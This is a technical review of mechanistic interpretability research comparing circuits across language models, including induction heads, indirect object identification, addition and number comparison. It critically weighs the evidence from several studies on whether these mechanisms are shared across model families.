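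*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes further components in larger models. The task used sequences in which a hidden context determined which token tended to follow which. Disabling heads that carried information about this context made the models' predictions and the attention of their induction heads less accurate. Disabling the same number of other heads did much less damage, and almost none in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. The circuit for this task therefore includes heads that a search for the standard pair would miss.

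### How the circuit forms

If training strongly favours one circuit, we would expect that circuit to recur. Muşat and colleagues studied this in a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. The model received a list of items, each followed by a label, then one of the items again, and had to give that item's label. The trained weights closely matched the usual induction mechanism. In the first layer, each position attended to the previous one, and in the second, the repeated item attended to the label whose preceding token matched it.

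They then simplified the network enough to analyse its training mathematically. Under their assumptions, 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training, however large the network is. Only three became large: one links each label to the item before it, one links the repeated item to the right label, and one passes that label to the output. When they trained only these three and held the others at zero, the induction head appeared slightly sooner. They also proved that the time an induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long.

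The 19 numbers include the ones that a GPT-2-style circuit would need, since the first layer could match identical items and the second could match a copied position with the next one, but training in this setting produced the usual circuit. However, the proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that every training step uses the average over all possible data. Training is therefore deterministic, so the proof cannot show whether different seeds would lead to different circuits. Real language models also learn from much less regular text, and how far the data favour induction over simpler shortcuts is a separate question.

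### Induction heads and function vectors

A mechanism can be present in every model but matter more in some than in others. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. For the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", that summary might be something like "give the opposite".

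To find function-vector heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output over intact prompts for the same task, and scored the head by how much this helped the model predict the correct answer. They scored induction heads with an attention measure much like prefix matching and did not test for copying.

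The comparison covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. In seven of the 12, no head was in the top 2 percent on both the induction score and the function-vector score. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. Even so, function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and induction heads typically ranked just as high on function-vector scores.

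This correlation can distort ablation experiments. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, the models became worse at few-shot learning (picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt). They then repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2 percent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. The difference in importance between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

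These results seem to contradict the earlier survey mainly because the two studies measure different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt also used the earlier measure, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, though less clearly in the largest. Induction heads help a model continue a long text that repeats names and phrases, which is a different skill from working out a task from ten examples.

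The two studies still disagree about small models. Olsson and colleagues found large effects in small models, but the later study found that in models with fewer than 160 million weights, removing either kind of head affected the loss difference no more than removing random heads did. Several differences in method could explain this. The earlier study removed one head at a time and held attention patterns fixed, while the later one removed groups of heads and spared heads that also scored high as the other kind.

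Yin and Steinhardt regard the growing importance of function-vector heads as evidence against strong universality. It is evidence that the same heads don't drive few-shot learning at every model size, but every model could still contain induction heads. They also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, and that no heads changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may make the more complex mechanism easier to learn. If so, two models could have different heads only because one is further into training.

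## Do language models identify the indirect object in the same way?

Induction heads can also be part of a longer chain of steps. Researchers have traced such a chain for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 and Pythia models solve it in broadly the same way. They detect that "John" occurs twice, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. The heads that do this vary between models and even during training, and at least one step works differently in some models. There is less evidence on newer model families, and it is harder to interpret.

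### The circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 test sentences. The two logits differed by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

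The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, an interchange intervention limited to chosen connections. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then replaced only what one head contributes directly to the logits, while holding the other heads fixed. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, they searched for the heads that influence those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, and 16 of them form the main chain:

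1. At "and", two previous-token heads record that the preceding token was "John".
2. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Four induction heads get the same information by attending to "and", where they find the record from step 1.
3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pass the information on to the queries of the name movers.
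4. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence. The information from step 3 steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

An induction head would normally predict "and" here, but in this circuit its output indicates the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues altered the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit gap fell at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 percent of that effect.

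The other ten heads are less intuitive. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the names they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. Eight backup name movers take over most of the copying if the regular ones stop working. When the researchers disabled all three regular name movers, the logit gap fell by only 5 percent.

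### How much the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by keeping its 26 heads and replacing every other head's output with an average. The logit gap fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87 percent of the model's performance. Researchers call this measure faithfulness.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and with fewer duplicate-token and induction heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit gap. The researchers therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. They did for randomly chosen heads and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, or 87 percent of the original logit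 gap. GPT-2 small must have other ways of finding the name that the 26 heads don't capture.

The study also left the MLP layers largely unexplained. Disabling any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but disabling all of these together made the model fail. When later studies report the "same circuit" in another model, they are comparing only the part of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues identified.

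### Sentences that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues summarised the algorithm in three steps: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. This rule gives no answer if "Mary was happy" is inserted just before John gives the drink, because both names then occur twice. GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" about 89 percent of the time, according to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024).

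The isolated circuit did better than the whole model. Its logit gap was 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the model, and when "Mary" occurred three times the figures were 3.17 and 1.23. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how they had isolated the circuit. They had replaced all connections outside it with averages, including those that would have signalled the repetition of "Mary". The circuit could then detect only the repetition of "John", which indicated the correct answer.

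A circuit search on the new sentences found all 26 heads again and added only connections from the repeated "Mary", 10 when the name appeared twice and 20 when it appeared three times. With these connections, the circuit's logit gap was 77 percent of the full model's for two occurrences and 78 percent for three. Three of the four S-inhibition heads still attended more to the second "John" than to the second "Mary", while the fourth attended to both about equally. One previous-token head favoured whichever name came first, and the model did better when "Mary" came first.

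GPT-2 small therefore seems to weigh several signals about which name to avoid, and the rule "remove repeated names" describes its output only on ordinary IOI sentences. Two models could match this rule equally well on those sentences but weigh the signals differently when both names repeat.

### GPT-2 medium and a second task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and found the same sequence of duplicate-token and induction heads, inhibition heads and mover heads. The heads have the same roles in both models, although no head in one has the same weights as a head in the other.

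The negative mover was an exception. In GPT-2 medium, this head attends only to the second "John" and lowers its logit, which helps the model answer correctly. It had the largest direct effect on the logit gap of any head. It is also influenced mostly by different heads than the ordinary movers are, so GPT-2 medium has two partly separate mechanisms for producing the answer, one that raises the logit for "Mary" and one that lowers the logit for "John".

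Merullo and colleagues also compared IOI with a task that looks quite different, in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads for either task, 25 (78 percent) were important for both. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to decide what to copy. In the colour task, the movers use the repeated object to locate the answer, rather than avoiding the repeated word as they do in IOI. Three "content gatherer" heads replace the inhibition heads in the colour task, and the negative mover has little effect.

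This difference suggested a causal test. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6 percent of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours listed. When the researchers forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, with no new mistakes. The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. This is good evidence that the inhibition and mover heads form a reusable mechanism. A third task, choosing a later year to complete a date range, shared only 3 of its 18 components with the IOI circuit, so the overlap between the other two tasks isn't just a product of the method.

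### Pythia during training

GPT-2 small and medium are versions of the same model, so comparing them reveals little about other model families. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved checkpoints each. They searched for circuits throughout 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest never learned IOI. In the others, name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the models improved at the task or just before.

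The heads did not keep their jobs. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. To find out whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured three links in the chain:

1. How much of the direct effect on the logits comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already appeared.
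2. How much of the influence on the name movers comes from S-inhibition heads.
3. How much of the influence on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads.

Once the circuit had formed, all three shares stayed fairly stable in every model with at least 160 million parameters. The first was above 70 percent, and the others were generally above 50 percent. This supports the claim that the main steps stay the same when individual heads change. The rest of the computation could still have changed, since for the second and third links up to about half of the influence came from heads that the researchers could not classify.

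Models do not learn all the steps at once. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a period in training when models do worse than chance on IOI because some heads already copy the repeated name, which the models have not yet learned to suppress. To check that these heads copy, the researchers left the sentence unchanged but replaced the information a head reads at the first "John" with that of another name. The heads promoted the new name, whereas heads that only detect repetition would have been unaffected. Two models could therefore use different steps at one point in training and the same steps later.

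### Where Pythia and GPT-2 differ

The clearest difference is in the heads that lower a name's logit. In GPT-2 small they lower "Mary" and hurt performance, but in Pythia they lower "John" and help. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names already have high logits by the time Pythia's copy-suppression heads act, and these heads then lower the name that occurs more often. They don't rely on the S-inhibition heads, so Pythia, like GPT-2 medium, has a second route to the answer.

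| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that raise "Mary" | Name movers | Name movers | Name movers |
| Name that other heads lower | "Mary" | "John" | "John" |
| Effect of lowering it | Hurts | Helps | Helps |
| Duplicate-token heads | Present | Present | Missing in the 160M model, present in larger ones |

GPT-2 medium matches the Pythia models here, so the difference does not separate the two families. The missing duplicate-token heads in Pythia-160M don't separate them either, and they are a smaller change, since induction heads can also signal the repetition. All these models share the algorithm if we describe it as "detect the repeated name and favour the other one", but not if we list every intermediate step, because GPT-2 small lacks the helpful suppression of "John" that the others have.

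Comparing head types may miss further differences. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) develops a similarity score that averages only 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each sentence, since averaging over many sentences would obscure details, and finds that the circuits cluster by sentence format. Many of the signals between heads recur across sentence types, but some are specific to certain types. For example, when the indirect object comes second, four heads mark it as the second item in a parallel pair.

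### Newer model families

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only some of its MLP components. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced each group's output with an average, and measured how often the right name was still the top prediction. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

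| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original accuracy, percent) | 90.4 | 87.8 | 58.6 |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Xu concludes that the three models implement the task in three different ways, because a different group of heads matters most in each, but the figures don't establish this. OLMoE's low accuracy comes from prompts where some other word outranks both names, so accuracy mixes up choosing between the names with predicting a name at all. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads reduced the logit gap between the names from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore matter in all three models.

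The result for Pythia's name movers is also ambiguous. Removing them did no harm, but removing name movers from GPT-2 small did almost none either, because backup heads compensated, and there they are clearly part of the circuit. When Xu removed Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together, the logit gap fell from 4.00 to −0.47, meaning the wrong name now had the higher logit. The effect of removing the previous-token heads, which are mostly in early layers, could reflect damage to much more than IOI.

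Xu's baseline for GPT-2 small is another reason for caution. Xu reports that the model prefers the right name on only 57 percent of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3 percent. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) supports the higher figure, with 225 errors in 26,000 new sentences. Xu's prompts or scoring probably differ from the usual test.

Families may also differ in how many heads they need. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed heads one at a time until the logit gap had fallen by 80 percent. Three Pythia models needed two to five removals, while three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, needed only one. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values.

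However, a model that fails when one head is disabled may still use other heads for the task. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer, where it cannot use the output of other heads. Disabling the attention heads in that layer also cut the models' accuracy at recalling facts by 97 and 93 percent. These heads probably do general work that many tasks depend on, and the heads that choose between the names may come later.

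The relationship between model size and the number of heads involved also depends on whether one counts the heads whose removal breaks the behaviour or the heads that sustain it. In Pythia, the number of heads that had to be removed did not grow steadily with model size. But Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that preserves at least 80 percent of performance, and found larger circuits in larger models (a correlation of 0.72 for IOI). Both results can be true, because removing one head can disable a large circuit.

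Gemma-3-4B doesn't fit the pattern in Qwen. *Test, then Route* (2026) used interchange interventions to rank the heads that carry the choice between the names to the last token. The strongest head accounted for only 27 percent of the change in the logit gap, and three of the top ten showed no sign of copying names. Indirect object identification seems to be spread over many heads in this model, even though Gemma 3, like Qwen, uses grouped-query attention. The two studies used different interventions, so neither result refutes the other, but together they make it doubtful that attention design alone explains the pattern in Qwen.

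None of these comparisons between families can isolate the cause of a difference. Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure as well as attention, and Venkatesh acknowledges that separating these would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The studies also examine only one training run of each model, so any difference in heads or steps between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M could come from the seed as well as the architecture or the data. Agreement among the Pythia models could likewise come from their shared architecture and training data.

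### When a network learns only this task

Small networks can perform IOI without the chain found in GPT-2. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained transformers without MLPs on sequences such as "John Mary John", followed by a marker. At the marker, the network had to give the name that occurred once. A network with one layer and one head gave each name a probability of about one half. A one-layer network with two heads and no more parameters was always right.

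The two heads divide the work in an unexpected way. One mainly adds both names to the output, and the other mainly adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one. In idealised form, the sum for this example is

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

The two heads' effects on the wrong name cancel out. Both heads are in the same layer, so one cannot detect the repetition and pass that information to the other. A single layer can still respond to repetition because each head's attention weights must add up to one, so the attention each name gets depends on which other names are present.

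Adhikari also trained a network with two layers of one head each, in which the first head did pass information to the second. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100 percent, removing it from the values by 93 percent, and removing it from the keys by 27 percent. Two heads trained on the same task and data therefore learned different steps depending on whether they were in one layer or two. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), reports that Mamba, a state-space model, uses another method, shifting the names forward by one position.

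The tiny networks had a much easier problem than a language model does. Their task had only six names and 60 possible sequences. Every training batch contained all 60, so the experiment did not test whether the two-head solution works on new combinations. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because the same heads have to serve many tasks, which is consistent with the overlap between the circuits for IOI and the colour task in GPT-2 medium.

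## Do other language-model mechanisms carry over from one family to another?

Indirect object identification mostly involves copying a word from the prompt. Addition requires producing a number that usually isn't in the prompt, which leaves more room for models to differ. Three groups of researchers have traced how pretrained language models add, and each described a different method.

### Addition on a helix

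*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 percent.

In all three models, nine coordinates captured much of how the activations represent a number. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, and the other eight place it on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this structure a generalised helix because a circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix.

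The last digit of an ordinary sum wraps around, so it can be computed on a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, with 36 degrees between neighboring numbers. For 36 + 59, the last digits 6 and 9 are at 216 and 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, 36 and 59 are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The full sum does not wrap around, and the steadily growing coordinate can distinguish 95 from 195.

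To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took its activation for the first number in one sum and inserted it while the model processed another sum. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the first sum's answer by 8.34. Inserting only the helix's approximation of the activation raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much, while a polynomial approximation raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect.

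They then traced the steps in GPT-J:

1. The tokens for the two numbers carry one helix each.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum.
4. The MLP layers from 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

Eleven MLP layers accounted for 95 percent of the effect of patching all 28, and 20 attention heads accounted for 84 percent of the effect of patching all 448. The model still completed 80 percent of the prompts with about 1 percent of its neurons active and the rest fixed at their averages.

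Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm, but their evidence covers only its beginning and end. They suspect that step 3 uses the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but say they could not isolate this calculation. A Pizza network also starts with numbers on circles and ends with a wave for the sum, so the results don't show whether the models use Clock, Pizza or another method.

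The models also represent the inputs more similarly than they represent the sum. The helix for the sum fitted Llama's activations less well than those of GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated MLP layers, which multiply two transformed copies of their input, may have led it to a modified algorithm. This is plausible but somewhat surprising, because the Clock algorithm's trigonometric identities require this kind of product.

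### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They concluded that the models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules rather than by using a single algorithm.

They first used interchange interventions to find the circuit for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit retained 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. In the middle and late MLP layers, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5 percent) were enough to retain most of that performance. Roughly 45 percent of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

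Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognise. One is active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the inputs falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, which ends up highest because 158 fits more of these patterns than any other number.

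Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. They counted a neuron as a match if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60 percent with the prompts that the rule predicted. The 91 percent is therefore the share of these neurons that roughly follow a rule, and the 96 percent measures whether the researchers found the right components. Neither figure measures how many answers the rules explain. To test this more directly, they disabled the neurons for one rule at a time and compared the effect on prompts that the rule should help with and prompts that it should not. They conclude from their tests that the combined rules explain most of the model's accuracy.

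### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traces how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59. It identifies two parallel paths. One combines approximate values to get about 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

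*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced the tracing method. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then follows the steps for a single prompt. The resulting graph can give a detailed picture of how the model computes one sum, but it does not by itself show what share of the model's additions work the same way.

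### Do the three accounts conflict?

The accounts largely agree that the models represent a number's last digit and its approximate size separately. On the helix, the circle that repeats every 10 numbers represents the last digit, while the longest circle and the steadily growing coordinate represent the approximate size. Claude also uses one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 carries information about size. GPT-J's mistakes fit this division too, because more than 70 percent of the wrong numbers it gave were off by exactly 10, which means the last digit was right and the size was wrong.

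Some of the disagreement is about the level of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to important neurons in GPT-J rise and fall in waves as the numbers being added change. A neuron that is active only near the top of such a wave appears to implement a rule such as "the sum ends in 4, 5 or 6".

The factual dispute is whether the model computes the sum before it chooses an answer. If it only combines separate rules, neurons can respond to the two inputs and directly increase the scores of particular answers. In the helix account, some layers build a representation of the sum, and later layers use it. Evidence from GPT-J favours the helix account, because late-layer neurons depend mainly on the sum, and replacing the last token's activation with the helix for the sum preserves much of the effect.

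The evidence from Llama is less clear. Kantamneni and Tegmark did their most detailed work on GPT-J, while Nikankin and colleagues did theirs on Llama 3 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that some of the neurons the other team found in Llama look unlike any they had found in GPT-J, so part of the disagreement could come from a real difference between the models.

### How widely models share number representations

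In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for repeating patterns in the number embeddings of many more models. These included transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, other language models such as Mamba, and older word embeddings that are not language models. The researchers measured how strongly the embeddings repeat at every possible period as the numbers increase. All the models had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10.

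However, Fu and colleagues found the same peaks when they counted how often each number occurs in the training text. A peak can therefore reflect how common different numbers are, even if the model has learned nothing useful about their digits.

To test whether number embeddings contain usable structure, researchers trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. They then trained linear probes to predict a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100. The transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network, scored 78. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored about 0, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

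A simplified version of an example from their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a model places each number below 100 on a line, at its last digit plus three times its tens digit. The average position rises with the last digit, which produces a peak at period 10. But 9 and 30 both land at position 9, so the last digit can't be read from the position.

Many models still contain the periodic features that the helix method needs. Fu and colleagues found nearly perfect probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 in pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Because this evidence comes from probes and not from interventions, it doesn't show that the models use these features to add.

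Learning to add does not guarantee this structure either. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, using two optimisers with two seeds each. When the numbers had up to nine digits and could take up several tokens, all the networks developed the same periods. When every number and every sum fitted into one token, the patterns varied with the optimiser and the seed, and with one optimiser only one of the two networks learned to answer new sums. The agreement among pretrained models therefore probably comes in large part from what they have in common, such as training on text with decimal numbers.

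### Comparing two numbers

The family comparisons below, like the IOI studies, cover only one training run per model, so they cannot show that a difference between families is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Agreement between families is more informative, because it means the models share a mechanism despite their differences.

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026), Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues compared six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". Four were from the Qwen family, and the others were Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. All six had an accuracy of at least 98 percent. The researchers swapped the two numbers to turn a "yes" question into a "no" question, then copied activations from the first run into the second. They measured how much of the difference between the two runs each attention head restored. The table gives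 the three strongest heads in each model, in percent:

| Model | Strongest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 32 | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 37 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 33 | 17 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that one or two heads write the "greater than" signal in the Qwen models, while many heads contribute to it in Llama and Gemma. The figures support this for Gemma but not for Llama, because Llama's strongest head stands out from the rest more than Qwen2.5 7B's does.

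The similarity within Qwen is also less complete than the paper suggests. Bhardia and colleagues traced connections between heads only in the four Qwen models, and they describe the same branching structure in all of them. The strongest connection had an effect of 40 percent in the 1.7B model and 15 percent in the 3B model, but 6 percent in the 7B model and 2 percent in the 4B model. The evidence for a shared circuit beyond the strongest heads therefore comes mainly from the two smallest models.

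The models also differ in where the answer first appears. In plots of the residual stream along its two main directions of variation, the "yes" and "no" questions overlapped in the Qwen models until the layer with the strongest heads. In Llama and Gemma, they separated, or began to, several layers before the strongest head. These plots are observational and could miss a signal in a less prominent direction. In Qwen2.5 3B, for example, a head in layer 20 influences the two strongest heads in layer 24, although the plot shows no separation before layer 24.

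Replacing activations at the first digit of either number affected all six models, across all three families. However, this similarity is only weak evidence that the models share an algorithm, because the first digit usually decides the comparison and almost any correct method has to use it.

### Four tasks in three models

Xu's comparison of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE covered three tasks besides IOI, for a total of 12 combinations of task and model. In one task, the model completes a sentence about an event that lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In another, it continues a series such as the days of the week. The third gives the home cities of two people and asks for one of those cities.

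As with IOI, Xu removed the heads whose attention best matched the pattern that the task seems to need, such as looking back at the starting year. For comparison, Xu also removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table gives the changes in accuracy for two of the tasks, in percentage points:

| Task | Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Selected for the task | −69 | −1 | −5 |
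| Later year | Previous-token | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Home city | Selected for the task | +37 | −27 | −9 |
| Home city | Previous-token | −6 | −32 | −38 |

Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations rely mainly on the same kind of head to a similar degree. The home-city task seems to contradict this, because previous-token heads matter most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and to a similar degree.

The later-year task also looks more uniform when measured by the logit gap between valid and invalid years instead of by accuracy. All three models start at 99.6 percent accuracy, so a circuit can lose much of its effect before the top prediction changes. Removing the selected heads reduced the logit gap by similar amounts in OLMo (by 2.0, from about 5.0) and OLMoE (by 2.3, from about 4.8).

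The results for continuing a series are harder to interpret. Removing the selected heads lowered OLMo's accuracy by 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layer lowered it by 58 on average. All the selected heads were in the first layer, where almost any damage affects the later layers. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads barely changed accuracy, while removing the previous-token heads lowered it by 58 points.

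Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models build many abilities on previous-token heads. OLMoE fits this proposal on three of the four tasks, but it is the only mixture-of-experts model in the study.

Selecting heads by attention can also pick the wrong ones. Removing the five selected heads in Pythia raised its accuracy on the home-city task from 49 to 86 percent. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever the task. When Xu excluded heads of this type, removing the newly selected heads lowered accuracy by 16 points. Some differences between models may therefore come from the selection method.

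Xu's main results come from interventions, unlike the plots of Bhardia and colleagues. Xu leaves open whether another training run of the same model would rely on the same kinds of heads. In Xu's earlier experiment with six runs of a small model, the individual induction heads varied with the seed.

### Two code models and two programming languages

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, tried to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the material by comparing Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 elements of Python and 57 of Rust, such as loops and import statements. For each element, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it in its normal role and 50 that had its keyword elsewhere, for example in a comment. Wilam then took the MLP outputs that were active for the element in its normal role and calculated what share of them stayed inactive when only the keyword appeared.

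The elements with the highest shares were largely the same in Qwen and DeepSeek. The rank correlation between the models was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The share peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and in layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, whichever language they were processing. For six simple Python keywords, Qwen had a burst of activity in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

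Wilam concludes that models represent the same things, but in different places and in different ways. The measurements could exaggerate both the similarity and the differences. A keyword that is common outside its normal role tends to get a low share in any model, so some of the similarity may come from the keywords themselves. Wilam also counted an output as active if it exceeded 0.5 in either direction, and used this threshold for both models and every layer. Typical activation sizes can vary, so the difference in layers may partly reflect scale. In Qwen's late layers, almost every output passed the threshold. Probes could identify the Python elements with at least 97.6 percent accuracy in every layer of Qwen, so the peak is not where the information first becomes available.

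Wilam tested the method with ablations only in Qwen and only for Python. Of the seven elements with reported results, four clearly depended on the identified outputs, two depended on them marginally, and one did not. Without ablations in DeepSeek, the comparison between the models is correlational.

### English and Chinese

The strongest evidence of a shared mechanism comes from models trained on different languages. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) translated IOI sentences into Chinese and compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a distilled version of the Chinese model CPM. The two models have the same architecture and size, but were trained independently and share almost no vocabulary. GPT-2 ranked the correct name above the other name in 99.5 percent of sentences, and CPM did so in 84.5 percent.

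Zhang and colleagues intervened on both models using path patching and found duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads in each. So the main sequence of steps was the same despite different seeds, training data and languages. Both models had the same architecture, so the comparison can't show whether a different architecture would lead to the same steps.

The models differ in the heads that lower a name's logit. GPT-2 small has negative name movers, while CPM has a head that uses information from the duplicate-token heads to lower the repeated name's logit. Training language probably doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models, which were trained mostly on English, also lower the repeated name's logit.

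Zhang and colleagues also studied models trained on both languages. In BLOOM-560M, they recorded how often each head contributed strongly to the task. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an unrelated English task. In path patching, the heads again had nearly the same roles in both languages.

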